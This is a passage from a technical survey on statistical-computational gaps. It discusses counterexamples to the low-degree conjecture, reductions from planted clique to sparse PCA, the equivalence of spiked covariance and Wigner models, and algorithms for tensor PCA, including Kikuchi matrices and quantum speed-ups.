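Neither of these graph distributions would appear in ordinary data. Robust subspace recovery is a much more natural problem. Some of the samples lie in an unknown low-dimensional subspace, and the rest are spread through the whole space. In *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery*, Jia and Vijayaraghavan (2026) found that low-degree polynomials fail on a very easy case of this problem.

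Each null sample is a Gaussian vector in n dimensions multiplied by a random Gaussian scale. In the planted distribution, each sample is exactly zero with probability n^(−c), for a constant c > 0. With n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, about 1 percent of planted samples are zero, or about nine out of 921. Null samples are never zero, so a detector can tell the two distributions apart by counting zeros. However, the low-degree advantage stays bounded up to a degree of order n^c/log n.

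Without the random scale, a simple polynomial in the lengths would expose the zeros, because the squared length of an ordinary Gaussian vector is nearly always close to n. With it, null samples come in many different lengths, and low-degree polynomials cannot isolate a small cluster at one point. Counting the samples near zero still works after small perturbations of every sample, or after fresh null samples replace a small fraction of the data. The example does not refute Hopkins's conjecture, because the coordinates of a null sample share a scale and so are not independent. But Wein notes that researchers also apply the low-degree method in settings where the null entries are dependent, and the example shows that the method can fail in such settings.

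Wein lists further failures on problems the conjecture doesn't cover. If the noise has infinite moments, polynomials no longer have finite means and variances, and other fast algorithms can do better. In the broadcasting problem, a label passes down a tree with random errors, and the solver must infer the root's label from the leaves. Belief propagation, a message-passing algorithm, does this optimally in polynomial time, while low-degree polynomials fail below a certain signal strength. Low-degree predictions also fail for number partitioning, the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with nearly equal sums.

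### When a vanishing advantage proves impossibility

Two papers from 2026 address when the failure of low-degree polynomials implies that all other methods fail too. *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (Hsieh, Kane and colleagues, 2026) proves such a result for strings of n bits whose distribution does not change when the bits are reordered. If the advantage tends to zero at a degree of order log n, then once noise is added at any fixed rate, no test can distinguish P from Q, even with unlimited time. Because of the symmetry, only the number of ones carries information, so the problem becomes one-dimensional.

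The proven result for Gaussian vectors is weaker. If the advantage is small enough, no test based on symmetric polynomials of degree up to about log n/log log n can succeed after noise is added. The hidden codes in graphs confirm an earlier suspicion that the strong result for bits is false for matrices.

In *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection*, Xuan Chen and Shuangping Li (2026) obtain an equally strong conclusion for some planted subgraphs. The null graph is sparse, with an average of c neighbours per vertex, and the planted model adds a randomly placed copy of a fixed graph Γ. The theorem depends on the treewidth of Γ, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree. A graph of small treewidth can be cut repeatedly into pieces that share only a few vertices. If the advantage vanishes at degree D and the treewidth is far below D/log n, no test detects Γ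 once noise is added. When c is at most 1 and D grows faster than log n, the treewidth condition is unnecessary.

The proof is difficult because the advantage controls only patterns with at most D edges, while a test may use larger ones. Chen and Li cut each large pattern into pieces small enough for the low-degree bound. Each time two pieces share a vertex, the bound worsens by a factor of n, while noise improves it by a factor of (1 − ε)² for every edge. The improvement outweighs the loss if each piece has many more edges than log n times the treewidth.

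Some restriction on Γ is necessary when c is large. Chen and Li construct graphs with few short cycles for which the advantage vanishes at degree (log n)², although an exhaustive search for an unusually dense set of vertices still detects these graphs after noise is added. This does not contradict the low-degree prediction, because the search takes far longer than polynomial time.

These theorems confirm the low-degree prediction only where detection is impossible even with unlimited computation, so they provide no evidence about whether there is a statistical-computational gap. For example, they cannot apply to planted cliques of size between 2 log₂ n and √n, which can be found with unlimited computation.

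### Planted clique and cryptography

The refutations do not directly apply to planted clique, because planted clique does not satisfy the conjecture's noise condition. For the same reason, the conjecture does not rule out a noise-sensitive algebraic algorithm for small cliques, like Gaussian elimination or LLL.

If the planted clique conjecture is true, however, no efficient algorithm can detect a planted clique with a greater advantage than low-degree polynomials, as *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique* proves. The result extends to small changes in the planted distribution, and to other distributions that satisfy a few technical properties. The proof assumes that planted clique is hard rather than relying on Hopkins's conjecture, so it offers no independent evidence of that hardness.

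The refutations matter more for new problems, which lack planted clique's long record of failed attacks. Some cryptographic proposals rely on such problems. *Low-degree Security of the Planted Random Subgraph Problem* (2024) studies one in which an attacker sees two random graphs and must decide whether the smaller one was planted in the larger. The paper bounds the low-degree advantage for smaller graphs of up to n^(1−ε) vertices. An earlier argument reached only √n because it covered every planted graph, including a clique. Buhai and colleagues advise "significant caution" about assumptions like this one because few people have yet tried to break them by other means.

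The lifting trick also has a precedent in cryptography. The McEliece cryptosystem disguises a structured code as a random one. Songtao Mao notes that attackers broke some variants by multiplying codewords entry by entry and observing that the products span an unusually small space.

### What a repaired conjecture would have to exclude

Both graph constructions store algebraic structure in columns of about log n bits. At a small constant noise rate, each column stays intact with probability n to a small negative power, so enough columns survive for an algebraic algorithm to work. Both papers extend their examples to Gaussian data by storing each bit in the sign of an entry. Adding a little Gaussian noise to every entry leaves most signs unchanged, so it does not stop the algorithm either.

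Songtao Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude low-dimensional algebraic structure that an efficient algorithm can still detect after noise. This condition is close to circular, because checking it means knowing whether an efficient detector exists. He leaves open how to replace it with a natural condition checkable from the definition of P. Requiring that P can be sampled in polynomial time without advice would exclude his example, but someone may find an explicit version of it.

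Researchers still use the conjecture as a rule of thumb. *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* (2026) relies on it to argue that a refutation algorithm is nearly optimal. The paper acknowledges the 2025 refutation but does not specify the required "niceness" conditions. Wein expects the low-degree prediction to hold for a broad class of models, but says any precise description of that class would need years of testing. Hopkins's version lasted about seven years before its first refutation on binary data.

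## Sparse principal components and the reduction from planted clique

The counterexamples to Hopkins's conjecture do not affect average-case reductions, because a reduction assumes nothing about the type of algorithm used. In *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, Berthet and Rigollet (2013) reduced planted clique to sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), which gave the first evidence from a reduction for a statistical-computational gap in a standard statistical problem.

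Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the direction in which data vary most. Sparse PCA restricts the search to directions that involve only a few variables. These are easier to interpret in gene-expression data, for example, where each sample lists the activity of thousands of genes.

In the usual model, the generator picks k of the n coordinates at random. It sets x to +1/√k or −1/√k on each of them by coin toss and to 0 elsewhere, so x has length one. It then draws N independent samples from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix I + βxxᵀ. Each sample has the form

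y = √β · g · x + z,

where g is a standard Gaussian number and z is a vector of n independent standard Gaussian numbers. The variance is 1 + β along x and 1 in every perpendicular direction. The null distribution has β = 0. Since −x produces the same data as x, the solver can only recover x up to sign.

### Four ways to find the direction

The methods below all start from the sample covariance matrix, the average of yyᵀ over the samples y. Each entry estimates the covariance of two coordinates with a random error of about 1/√N. The planted direction adds β/k to the variance of each of the k chosen coordinates, and β/k or −β/k to the covariance of each pair of them.

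Ordinary PCA computes the leading eigenvector of this matrix and ignores sparsity. When n is comparable to N, noise alone produces large eigenvalues. If N = n, for example, the largest is close to 4, even though the true variance is 1 in every direction. *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2019) reviews the resulting sharp transition, in which PCA works only if β exceeds √(n/N). With N = n, the largest eigenvalue rises to 4.5 when β = 2, but for β up to 1 it stays at 4 and the leading eigenvector is almost unrelated to x.

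Diagonal thresholding keeps the coordinates with the largest sample variances. The extra variance β/k has to exceed the largest of n random errors, so β must be at least of order k√(log n/N). Covariance thresholding also uses the off-diagonal entries of the sample covariance matrix. It sets the small ones to zero and computes the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix, which lowers the requirement on β to order k/√N. The spectral method for planted clique removes a logarithmic factor from the requirement for degree counting in much the same way.

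Exhaustive search tries every set of k coordinates and computes the largest variance in any direction supported on that set. Because it takes the maximum over roughly n^k sets, the random error grows to about √(k log n/N), and β has to be of that order for the test to succeed. Berthet and Rigollet prove that for k below n^0.49, no test of any kind improves on this by more than a constant factor.

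They also analyse a semidefinite program that relaxes the exhaustive search. For a unit vector u with k nonzero entries, the matrix uuᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, trace 1, and entries whose absolute values sum to at most k. The program optimizes over all matrices with these properties, so its maximum is an upper bound on the sample variance in every k-sparse direction, and it can be used for refutation as well as detection. Like diagonal thresholding, it needs β of order k√(log n/N). In *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation*, Iakovidis and Pensia (2026) produce related certificates in time of order n² for very small k, whereas general-purpose solvers need at least n⁴.

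### The hard range

Suppose that N is of order n, and write k = n^a and β = n^b. Exhaustive search then needs b above (a−1)/2, covariance thresholding needs b above a − 1/2, and ordinary PCA needs b above 0. This gives the phase diagram in Wein's survey:

- Recovery is impossible for b below (a−1)/2.
- Polynomial-time algorithms succeed for b above min(0, a − 1/2).
- Between these values, recovery is possible but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm.

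For a = 0.4 and n = N = 1,000,000, k is about 250. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the hard range of β runs from n^(−0.3), about 0.016, to n^(−0.1), about 0.25. If β is fixed at 0.25, exhaustive search needs about k/β², or 4,000, samples, while covariance thresholding needs about k²/β², or a million. The hard range is widest at k = √n, where its ends differ by a factor of n^(1/4), about 32 for a million coordinates.

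The ignored factors matter in practice. At β = 0.25, a planted coordinate has variance 1.001, but the largest chance error among a million sample variances is about 0.007. A typical planted coordinate would stand out only once β reached about 1.7, where ordinary PCA already works.

Lower bounds for restricted algorithms agree with the phase diagram. Potechin and Rajendran's sum-of-squares lower bounds apply when N is smaller than both k²/β² and n/β² by a small polynomial factor, under mild extra conditions.

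### Trading running time for signal

Ding and colleagues connect diagonal thresholding to exhaustive search through a family of algorithms with an adjustable size ℓ. The algorithm tries every vector v that has ℓ entries equal to +1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere, and looks for the one along which the samples vary most. If v matches ℓ nonzero entries of x, signs included, then the inner product of v with a sample has variance

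ℓ + βℓ²/k,

compared with ℓ for pure noise. The relative increase is βℓ/k. The largest relative error among all candidates is about √(ℓ log n/N), so the search succeeds once β is of order k√(log n/(ℓN)). With ℓ = 1 this is diagonal thresholding, and with ℓ = k it is the full search. Quadrupling ℓ halves the signal needed, while the running time, n^O(ℓ), rises to about its fourth power.

In the million-coordinate example with β = 0.05, ℓ must be about 25, ignoring logarithms. This gives roughly 10^132 candidates, compared with more than 10^1,000 for the full search. Neither search is practical, but the smaller one is substantially faster for large n. When N is of order n, its running time is about exp(k²/(β²n)), which is less than exponential in k throughout the hard range.

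To recover x, the algorithm splits the samples in half. It uses one half to find the best v, multiplies the other half's covariance matrix (minus the identity) by v, and keeps the coordinates where the result is large. Since v overlaps substantially with x, this amplifies the signal enough to identify all k coordinates and their signs.

Ding and colleagues also show that the low-degree advantage stays bounded up to degrees of about k²/(β²N), which suggests that no algorithm achieves a better trade-off. For some other problems, there seems to be no trade-off, and the time required seems to jump from polynomial to nearly exponential at a single signal strength.

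### What an average-case reduction has to do

An average-case reduction from planted clique to sparse PCA is a fast randomized map from graphs to lists of samples. It must turn graphs whose edges are chosen by coin tosses into samples that follow the null distribution, and graphs with a planted clique into samples that follow the planted distribution. The match can be approximate, with the error measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose the distances for the null and planted cases add up to δ, and a sparse PCA detector has false-alarm and miss probabilities that add up to ε. Applying the map and then the detector gives a clique detector whose error probabilities add up to at most ε + δ.

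The map must do more than preserve the right answer. Let A be the adjacency matrix of a graph, with 1 for each edge and 0 elsewhere. The maximum of uᵀAu over unit vectors u with k nonzero entries is k − 1 exactly when the graph contains a k-clique, so computing this maximum is NP-hard in general. But A looks nothing like the covariance matrix of Gaussian samples, so an algorithm that succeeds on nearly all Gaussian data might fail on every such matrix.

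### From a clique to samples

Berthet and Rigollet's reduction starts with a graph on m vertices that may contain a planted clique of K vertices, with K below √m. It proceeds as follows:

1. Write +1 for each joined pair of vertices and −1 for each unjoined pair.
2. Choose N vertices at random as columns and a separate set of vertices as rows, which gives a rectangular table.
3. For each column, toss a coin to decide whether to flip all its signs.
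4. Add rows of coin tosses if the table has fewer than n rows, and output each column as a sample.

In a null graph, every entry is a fair coin toss. In a planted graph, k of the row vertices belong to the clique. A column whose vertex is also in the clique has equal entries in those k rows. Every other column consists of coin tosses. Let x be 1/√k on the k rows and 0 elsewhere. The squared component along x is k for a clique column and averages 1 for any other column. A fraction K/m of the columns are clique columns, so the variance along x is 1 + (k−1)K/m, and β is about kK/m. With K just below √m and N proportional to m, this is about k/√N, the computational threshold.

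For example, take a clique of 1,000 vertices in a graph of four million, and use a million vertices as rows and another million as columns. About 250 clique vertices fall among the rows, so k is about 250 and β is about 0.06, inside the hard range. A fast detector at this signal strength would detect a clique half the size of √m. (The columns are not quite independent, because they share a fixed number of clique vertices. The proof therefore uses a smaller fraction of the vertices as columns.)

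These samples are not Gaussian. About 250 of the million columns contain all the signal, whereas in the Gaussian model every sample contains a little of it. Berthet and Rigollet therefore require a test to work for every distribution whose sample variances are about as stable as those of Gaussian data. Their semidefinite program meets this requirement, so for such robust tests k/√N is the right threshold up to logarithms. In *Statistical and computational trade-offs in estimation of sparse principal components* (2014), Wang, Berthet and Samworth extended the argument to estimating x, assuming only that finding the whole clique is hard. Neither result rules out a fast algorithm that relies on the data being exactly Gaussian.

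### Reaching the threshold with Gaussian data

Converting each column separately into a Gaussian sample cannot close this gap. The total variation distance between a single column's distributions with and without a clique is at most about K/m. The corresponding distance for a Gaussian sample is about β, and no map can increase total variation distance. So β could be at most about K/m, which is 0.00025 in the example, far below the statistical threshold of 0.016.

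The reduction therefore has to mix the columns. Brennan, Bresler and Huleihel (2018), in *Reducibility and Computational Lower Bounds for Problems with Planted Sparse Structure*, replace the entries with Gaussian numbers whose means differ slightly between edges and non-edges, then apply a random rotation that spreads the clique's signal over all samples. The result follows the Gaussian model, but β is only about k²/N. For k = 250 and N = 1,000,000, β is about 0.06, while the known algorithms need about 0.25. When k is below N^(1/3), k²/N falls below the statistical threshold, so the reduction does not show a gap.

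Brennan and Bresler (2019), in *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA*, trace the loss to the format of the output. The clique fills about k² entries of the adjacency matrix, so their squares sum to about k². In a list of samples, the squares of the planted part sum to about βN, so a reduction that preserves the sum gives β = k²/N. In the covariance matrix, scaled so that the noise in each entry has variance about 1, the corresponding sum is β²N. Setting this equal to k² gives β = k/√N, the computational threshold. A clique has structure along both rows and columns, as a covariance matrix does, while a table of independent samples has structure only along its coordinates.

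Their main reduction therefore builds a covariance matrix first. It makes several noisier but independent copies of the graph and turns their entries into Gaussian numbers. The covariance matrix should have larger diagonal entries at the planted coordinates, but a graph has no diagonal and the planted location is unknown. The reduction adds artificial diagonal entries and hides them by placing the graph at random inside a larger matrix. It then combines the copies into a covariance matrix, takes the matrix square root and multiplies by part of a random rotation, which produces N independent Gaussian samples.

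This reduction works even under the much weaker conjecture that cliques are hard to detect up to size m^α, for some α below 1/2. The threshold k/√N is then still correct for all k up to about N^(α/3). A polynomial-time algorithm that improved on this threshold by a small power of N throughout the very sparse range would detect cliques of size m^α for every fixed α > 0. The range is narrow because the proof requires N to be far larger than m³. With a million samples, it extends only to about k = 10, even when α = 1/2.

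To cover larger k, Brennan and Bresler start from the point where the 2018 reduction is optimal, k = √N and β close to 1. They keep a random subset of the planted coordinates and replace the others with noise, which reduces k and β by the same factor. With a million samples, they start at k = 1,000 and β = 1, and keeping a quarter of the coordinates gives k = 250 and β = 0.25. Together with the 2018 result for k above √N, this covers the whole hard range when N is of order n. They assume the full conjecture up to √m and use a version of the model in which k and β may vary slightly. They leave part of the range open for the version that fixes both exactly.

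### How far the conditional result reaches

If the planted clique conjecture holds, these reductions rule out every polynomial-time algorithm in the hard range, including algebraic ones like those that refuted the low-degree conjecture. If it fails, sparse PCA could still be hard, because the reductions run only from planted clique to sparse PCA. Brennan and Bresler list as an open problem an equivalence between sparse PCA and planted dense subgraph, the variant of planted clique in which the hidden group is denser than the rest of the graph but not fully connected.

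A reduction from planted clique also cannot rule out quasi-polynomial algorithms for sparse PCA, because exhaustive search solves planted clique in time m^O(log m). Yet the best known algorithms for sparse PCA take time exp(n^δ), for some δ > 0, in most of the hard range. Brennan and Bresler partly close this gap by reducing from planted dense subgraph with a density difference of m^(−ε), which has no known quasi-polynomial algorithm. Their reduction rules out quasi-polynomial algorithms for sparse PCA at a slightly lower signal strength, provided that none exists for the dense subgraph problem.

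### Reductions in both directions

NP-complete problems all reduce to one another, so a researcher can study any one in place of the rest, but reductions between statistical problems mostly run one way, from planted clique to other problems. In *Computational Equivalence of Spiked Covariance and Spiked Wigner Models via Gram-Schmidt Perturbation*, Bresler and Harbuzova (2025) prove the first equivalence between two widely studied models of this kind. The spiked covariance model is the sparse PCA model above. In the spiked Wigner model, the solver observes a single symmetric matrix λxxᵀ + W, where W is symmetric Gaussian noise with independent entries on and above the diagonal.

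Subtracting the identity from the sample covariance matrix and multiplying by √N gives a matrix whose mean is β√N · xxᵀ, so λ corresponds to β√N. In the million-sample example, the hard range for λ runs from √k to k, or from about 16 to about 250. The noise in the two models differs, though, because the entries of a sample covariance matrix depend on one another. This dependence is too weak to detect when N is far larger than n³, and the two models then nearly coincide. If N is far smaller than n³, a test with unlimited time can distinguish their noise almost perfectly.

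Bresler and Harbuzova construct the first reductions from the covariance model to the Wigner model. Reductions in the other direction already existed. They split the data into two copies with independent noise, apply Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization to the coordinates of one copy, and multiply the result by the other copy. Gram–Schmidt turns a list of vectors into perpendicular unit vectors. If there is no planted direction, the entries of the resulting matrix are exactly independent Gaussians. The difficult part is proving that a planted direction survives, because each Gram–Schmidt step depends on all the earlier ones and could distort the direction.

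When the number of samples N is far above n³, every point in the Wigner model's hard range is equivalent to the corresponding point in the covariance model's. When N is of order n, the equivalence covers the computational thresholds. These results do not depend on the planted clique conjecture, and they also transfer running times longer than polynomial. For N between n and n³, the equivalence is incomplete, mainly because the existing reductions from the Wigner model to the covariance model do not cover the whole threshold.

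## Tensor principal component analysis

The spiked Wigner model hides a vector in a noisy matrix. If the vector consists of random signs rather than mostly zeros, there is no statistical-computational gap, because the leading eigenvector starts to work at the same signal strength as the best possible method. With a third dimension, a gap appears even without sparsity. Montanari and Richard (2014), in *A statistical model for tensor PCA*, introduced the standard model. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, and that number is its order. The generator picks a random vector x of length one in n dimensions, and the solver sees the order-3 tensor Y = λx^(⊗3) + Z, whose entries are

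Y_ijk = λ·x_i·x_j·x_k + Z_ijk.

The noise terms Z_ijk are independent standard Gaussian numbers, and λ measures the signal. The null distribution has λ = 0. In the order-p version, the entries have p indices and the signal is a product of p coordinates of x. (Many papers use a vector of length √n or weaker noise, which changes the formulas for λ but not the problem.)

For n = 10,000, the tensor has a trillion entries. If λ = 1,000 and every coordinate of x is 0.01 or −0.01, the signal in each entry has absolute value 0.001, while the noise has standard deviation 1.

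### The statistical threshold

The maximum likelihood estimator is the unit vector v that maximizes Σ Y_ijk·v_i·v_j·v_k. At v = x, this sum equals λ plus a standard Gaussian random variable.

In pure noise, any fixed v has a standard Gaussian score. But a grid fine enough to cover the unit sphere needs exponentially many points in n, and the largest of that many Gaussian scores is of order √n. Montanari and Richard take the exact constant from the theory of spin glasses, which are models of disordered magnets. In the scaling used here, the highest score in a null tensor of order 3 is about 1.66√n, or 166 for n = 10,000.

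Let τ be the inner product of the winning vector v with x, which we call the overlap. The score of v is at most about λτ³ + 1.66√n. Since v scores at least as high as x, τ³ must be at least about 1 − 1.66√n/λ. For λ = 1,000, the overlap is therefore above 0.94. Montanari and Richard also prove that no estimator is accurate when λ is below about 0.3√n. The statistical threshold therefore scales as √n for every fixed tensor order p.

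Finding the highest score is NP-hard in general. Physicists predict that in random tensors the score has exponentially many local maxima, so a search that only increases the score is likely to stop at a wrong one.

### Algorithms that start from a random guess

Power iteration finds the leading eigenvector of a matrix, and it has a natural version for tensors. Given a guess u, it computes the vector with coordinates Σ Y_ijk·u_j·u_k (summed over j and k), rescales it to length one and repeats. If u has overlap τ with x and is independent of the noise, the new vector before rescaling is

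λτ²·x + (a vector of n standard Gaussian numbers).

A random guess has an overlap τ of about 1/√n, so the signal term has length λ/n. The noise vector has a component of about 1 along x by chance, so the signal matters only when λ exceeds about n, which is 10,000 in the example. For a matrix, the signal term is λτ·x, so λ only has to exceed about √n.

Approximate message passing adds a correction to each step that removes the influence of the previous guess. This makes its progress easy to predict. Let τ_t now be the ratio of signal to noise in the estimate after t steps, and let β = λ√(3/n). Montanari and Richard show that, for order 3 and large n,

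τ_(t+1) = β·τ_t² / (1 + τ_t²).

When the ratio is small, each step roughly squares it, so it shrinks. For n = 10,000 and λ = 173, β is 3. A starting ratio above 0.38 then converges to 2.62, while a smaller one falls to zero. Equivalently, a starting overlap above 0.36 leads to an overlap of 0.93, but a random start has an overlap of only about 0.01. At this signal strength, the data contain enough information to estimate the signal, and the algorithm would estimate it well from a good first guess.

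Gradient descent and Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added random motion, get stuck in the same way. For a tensor of order p, all these methods need λ to scale as n^((p−1)/2).

### Unfolding the tensor

Another approach rearranges the tensor into a matrix M with n rows and n² columns, one column for each pair (j, k). The planted part of M is λ·x·wᵀ, where w is the unit vector with coordinates x_j·x_k. The largest singular value of the noise part is about n, so comparing singular values directly suggests that λ must again exceed n.

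The n × n matrix MMᵀ gives a much better threshold. Without a signal, each of its diagonal entries is a sum of n² squares and is close to n². Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of n² products with mean zero, so its size is about n. The noise therefore contributes n² times the identity matrix, plus a random symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between about −2n^(3/2) and 2n^(3/2). The identity raises all eigenvalues equally and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged, so it does no harm. The signal contributes λ²·x·xᵀ, and the leading eigenvector starts to align with x when λ² exceeds n^(3/2), or

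λ > n^(3/4).

For n = 10,000, this is 1,000. With λ = 1,500, the noise eigenvalues extend to about 2 million above n² = 100 million, and the planted eigenvalue is about 2.7 million above n². The leading eigenvector then has an overlap of about 0.9 with x.

Montanari and Richard conjectured this threshold from a heuristic argument and simulations, and Hopkins, Shi and Steurer proved it in 2015 for the model with independent noise entries. For even p, the tensor unfolds into a square matrix with n^(p/2) rows, and the threshold is n^(p/4). The thresholds for n = 10,000, ignoring constants, are:

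| Order p | Unlimited computation, √n | Unfolding, n^(p/4) | Random start, n^((p−1)/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (matrix) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Unfolding also provides the good first guess that power iteration lacks. *A Random Matrix Analysis of Symmetric Tensor Unfolding* (2026) lists several iterative algorithms that start from unfolding. Once the overlap is a constant such as 1/2, the signal term λτ²·x is far longer than the noise vector, whose length is √n. *The Kikuchi Hierarchy and Tensor PCA* (Wein, El Alaoui and Moore, 2019) shows that a single step then brings the overlap close to 1. So for p ≥ 3, the best polynomial-time algorithm should recover either almost nothing or almost everything, depending on λ, whereas for matrices the best overlap rises gradually with the signal strength.

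### Certifying that a tensor is pure noise

Hopkins, Shi and Steurer also showed that degree-4 sum-of-squares succeeds at signal strength n^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. Their argument bounds the score of every unit vector v in a null tensor. Let Z_i be the n × n slice of the noise with first index i. The score of v is Σ v_i·(vᵀZ_i·v), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its square is at most Σ (vᵀZ_i·v)². This sum is a quadratic form in the n² products v_a·v_b, with an n² × n² matrix. The matrix's mean contributes only n to the sum and its random part at most about n^(3/2), so no unit vector can score much more than n^(3/4).

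Unfolding is much weaker for refutation than for detection. The largest singular value of M is a valid upper bound on the score, but it is about n. The eigenvalues of MMᵀ all share a term of n², which a detector can ignore but a certified bound must include.

Potechin and Rajendran prove that sum-of-squares cannot do much better. For a constant C > 0 and small ε > 0, even degree-n^(Cε) sum-of-squares cannot certify a bound below n^(p/4−ε), although the true maximum is of order √n.

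### Why message passing gave the wrong threshold

In many inference problems, message passing performs as well as any known polynomial-time algorithm, so researchers in statistical physics treat its failure as a sign of hardness. For order-3 tensors, this reasoning puts the computational threshold at a signal strength of order n, but a simple eigenvector calculation succeeds at order n^(3/4).

The discrepancy comes from what the algorithms store. Tensor power iteration keeps n numbers, one for each coordinate, and computes the value for a pair (j, k) as the product u_j u_k. If both factors are nearly pure noise, the product is even noisier. Unfolding can also be run as an iteration, but it keeps a separate number for each pair. It alternates between v = Mᵀu, which computes n² pair values from the tensor, and u = Mv, which turns them back into n coordinate values. Weak evidence about pairs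 can then accumulate before any single coordinate is known.

Message passing corresponds to an approximation in physics, the Bethe free energy, that uses only beliefs about single variables and pairs of variables. In 1951, Ryoichi Kikuchi proposed more accurate approximations that use beliefs about larger groups. Wein and colleagues used these to derive a family of algorithms that reaches the sum-of-squares threshold. The physics approach had failed because it used only the lowest level of approximation. Gamarnik and Zadik repaired local search for planted clique in a similar way, by searching among larger sets.

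### The Kikuchi matrix

The construction is simplest when p is even and each coordinate x_i is s_i/√n, where s_i is a random sign. The solver chooses a level ℓ ≥ p/2 and builds a matrix whose rows and columns correspond to the sets of ℓ indices. If the symmetric difference S△T (the indices in exactly one of S and T) has p elements, the matrix entry for S and T is the tensor entry at those p indices. Otherwise it is 0. For p = 4 and ℓ = 3, the matrix entry for {1, 2, 3} and {1, 4, 5} is Y_2345.

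Let s_S be the product of the signs s_i over the set S. Then s_S·s_T equals the product of the signs over S△T, because any sign in both sets is squared to 1. The planted part of each nonzero entry is therefore λ·n^(−p/2)·s_S·s_T, as in a matrix with a hidden vector whose entries are the signs s_S.

To find the signal needed, we compare the planted eigenvalue with the noise:

1. Each row has d nonzero entries, one for every way to replace p/2 elements of S with p/2 new ones. For ℓ far below n, d is of order (nℓ)^(p/2).
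2. The vector of signs s_S gives an eigenvalue of at least about λ·n^(−p/2)·d.
3. There are about n^ℓ rows. A standard inequality for random matrices, the matrix Chernoff bound, limits the largest noise eigenvalue to about √(2dℓ·log n).
4. The planted eigenvalue is larger when λ exceeds about n^(p/2)·√(ℓ·log n/d). Substituting (nℓ)^(p/2) for d gives

λ of order n^(p/4) · ℓ^(−(p−2)/4) · √(log n).

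The matrix has about n^ℓ rows, so the running time is n^O(ℓ). At ℓ = p/2, S and T must be disjoint, and the algorithm is essentially unfolding. Setting ℓ = n in the formula gives n^(p/4 − (p−2)/4) = √n, which is the statistical threshold up to the logarithm, but the running time is then exponential. If the matrix included all 2^n subsets, its leading eigenvector would be exactly the maximum likelihood solution among sign vectors.

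For p = 4, the required signal is proportional to n/√ℓ, so quadrupling ℓ halves it. If n = 10,000 and we ignore constants and logarithms, raising ℓ from 1 to 100 lowers the required signal from 10,000 to 1,000. The matrix then has about 10^242 rows.

Each entry v_S of the leading eigenvector v estimates the product s_S, but the goal is to recover the individual signs. If S△T = {i, j}, then v_S·v_T estimates s_i·s_j. For each pair i, j, Wein and colleagues sum these estimates to get the (i, j) entry of an n × n matrix, then take that matrix's leading eigenvector. They use a related matrix for odd p.

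### Whether more polynomial time helps

The factor √(log n) leaves open whether any constant level ℓ improves on unfolding. For a fixed ℓ, this factor outweighs the gain from a power of ℓ as n grows, while unfolding runs in nearly linear time and works without the logarithm.

Kothari and Xu (2025), in *Smooth Trade-off for Tensor PCA via Sharp Bounds for Kikuchi Matrices*, removed this factor for all orders p ≥ 3 and for levels up to a small power of n. Raising ℓ from one constant to a sufficiently larger one therefore lowers the required signal by a constant factor while keeping the running time polynomial, though longer, so tensor PCA has no single sharp computational threshold.

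The proof is difficult because the matrix has about n^(2ℓ) entries built from only n^p independent random numbers. If the nonzero entries were independent, the largest noise eigenvalue would be about 2√d. Kothari and Xu show that for ℓ much larger than p, the repeated entries increase it by a factor of order √ℓ.

There is evidence that this trade-off is close to optimal. Fu and Sohn (2026), in *Low-degree estimation thresholds in planted hypergraphs and tensor PCA*, consider recovery by polynomials of degree D when the coordinates of the hidden vector are independent draws from a fixed distribution with mean zero. If λ is below a small constant times

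n^(p/4) · D^(−(p−2)/4),

the polynomials do no better than a constant guess. This is the Kikuchi trade-off with D in place of ℓ. Earlier work had established the same dependence for detection, and for recovery when the vector is uniform on a sphere. The new theorem covers many more distributions, but only for D up to a small power of n. For Gaussian coordinates and p = 3, that power is 3/35, a limit that Fu and Sohn think probably comes from their method of proof.

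They find a sharp threshold in a sparse version of the problem. Each coordinate of the hidden vector is 1 with probability ρ and 0 otherwise, with ρ well above 1/√n, and λ now measures the signal in a single tensor entry. If p = 3 and the solver sees each triple of distinct indices once, with noise of variance one, the critical value is

λ = 1/(√e · nρ²).

For n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, this is about 0.006. If λ is below the critical value by any fixed percentage, polynomials of degree n^δ, for some δ > 0, are almost useless. If λ is above it by any fixed percentage, a polynomial of degree about log n recovers nearly all the nonzero coordinates. Fu and Sohn turn this polynomial into a polynomial-time algorithm. The polynomial adds up contributions from tree-shaped patterns. Listing them all would take too long, so the algorithm colours the indices at random and counts only the trees whose vertices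 all have different colours, building them up from smaller trees.

### Quantum speed-ups

A classical computer needs at least n^ℓ steps to write down one vector for the Kikuchi matrix, while a quantum computer can represent such a vector in about ℓ·log₂ n qubits. In 2020, Matthew Hastings published a quantum algorithm for tensor PCA that takes about n^(ℓ/4) steps, a quartic speed-up. Schmidhuber and colleagues simplified the method and extended it to noisy k-XOR.

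The algorithm prepares a starting state and measures whether it contains a component with a large eigenvalue. The chance of finding one is the squared overlap between the state and the planted eigenvectors. For a random state, this chance is about n^(−ℓ). Amplitude amplification, the technique behind Grover's search algorithm, needs only the square root of the expected number of attempts, so the time falls to about n^(ℓ/2).

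The other square root comes from a better starting state, which the algorithm builds from the tensor. At λ = n^(p/4), the normalized tensor has a squared overlap of about λ²/n^p = n^(−p/2) with the planted part. Combining ℓ/p copies gives a squared overlap of n^(−ℓ/2), and amplitude amplification reduces the time to n^(ℓ/4). A better start helps the classical algorithm much less, because every multiplication by the matrix still takes at least n^ℓ steps.

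Using the same data for the matrix and the starting state makes them dependent, which complicates the proof. Hastings dealt with this by adding fresh noise. For k-XOR, Schmidhuber and colleagues set aside a small share of the equations for the starting state and built the matrix from the rest.

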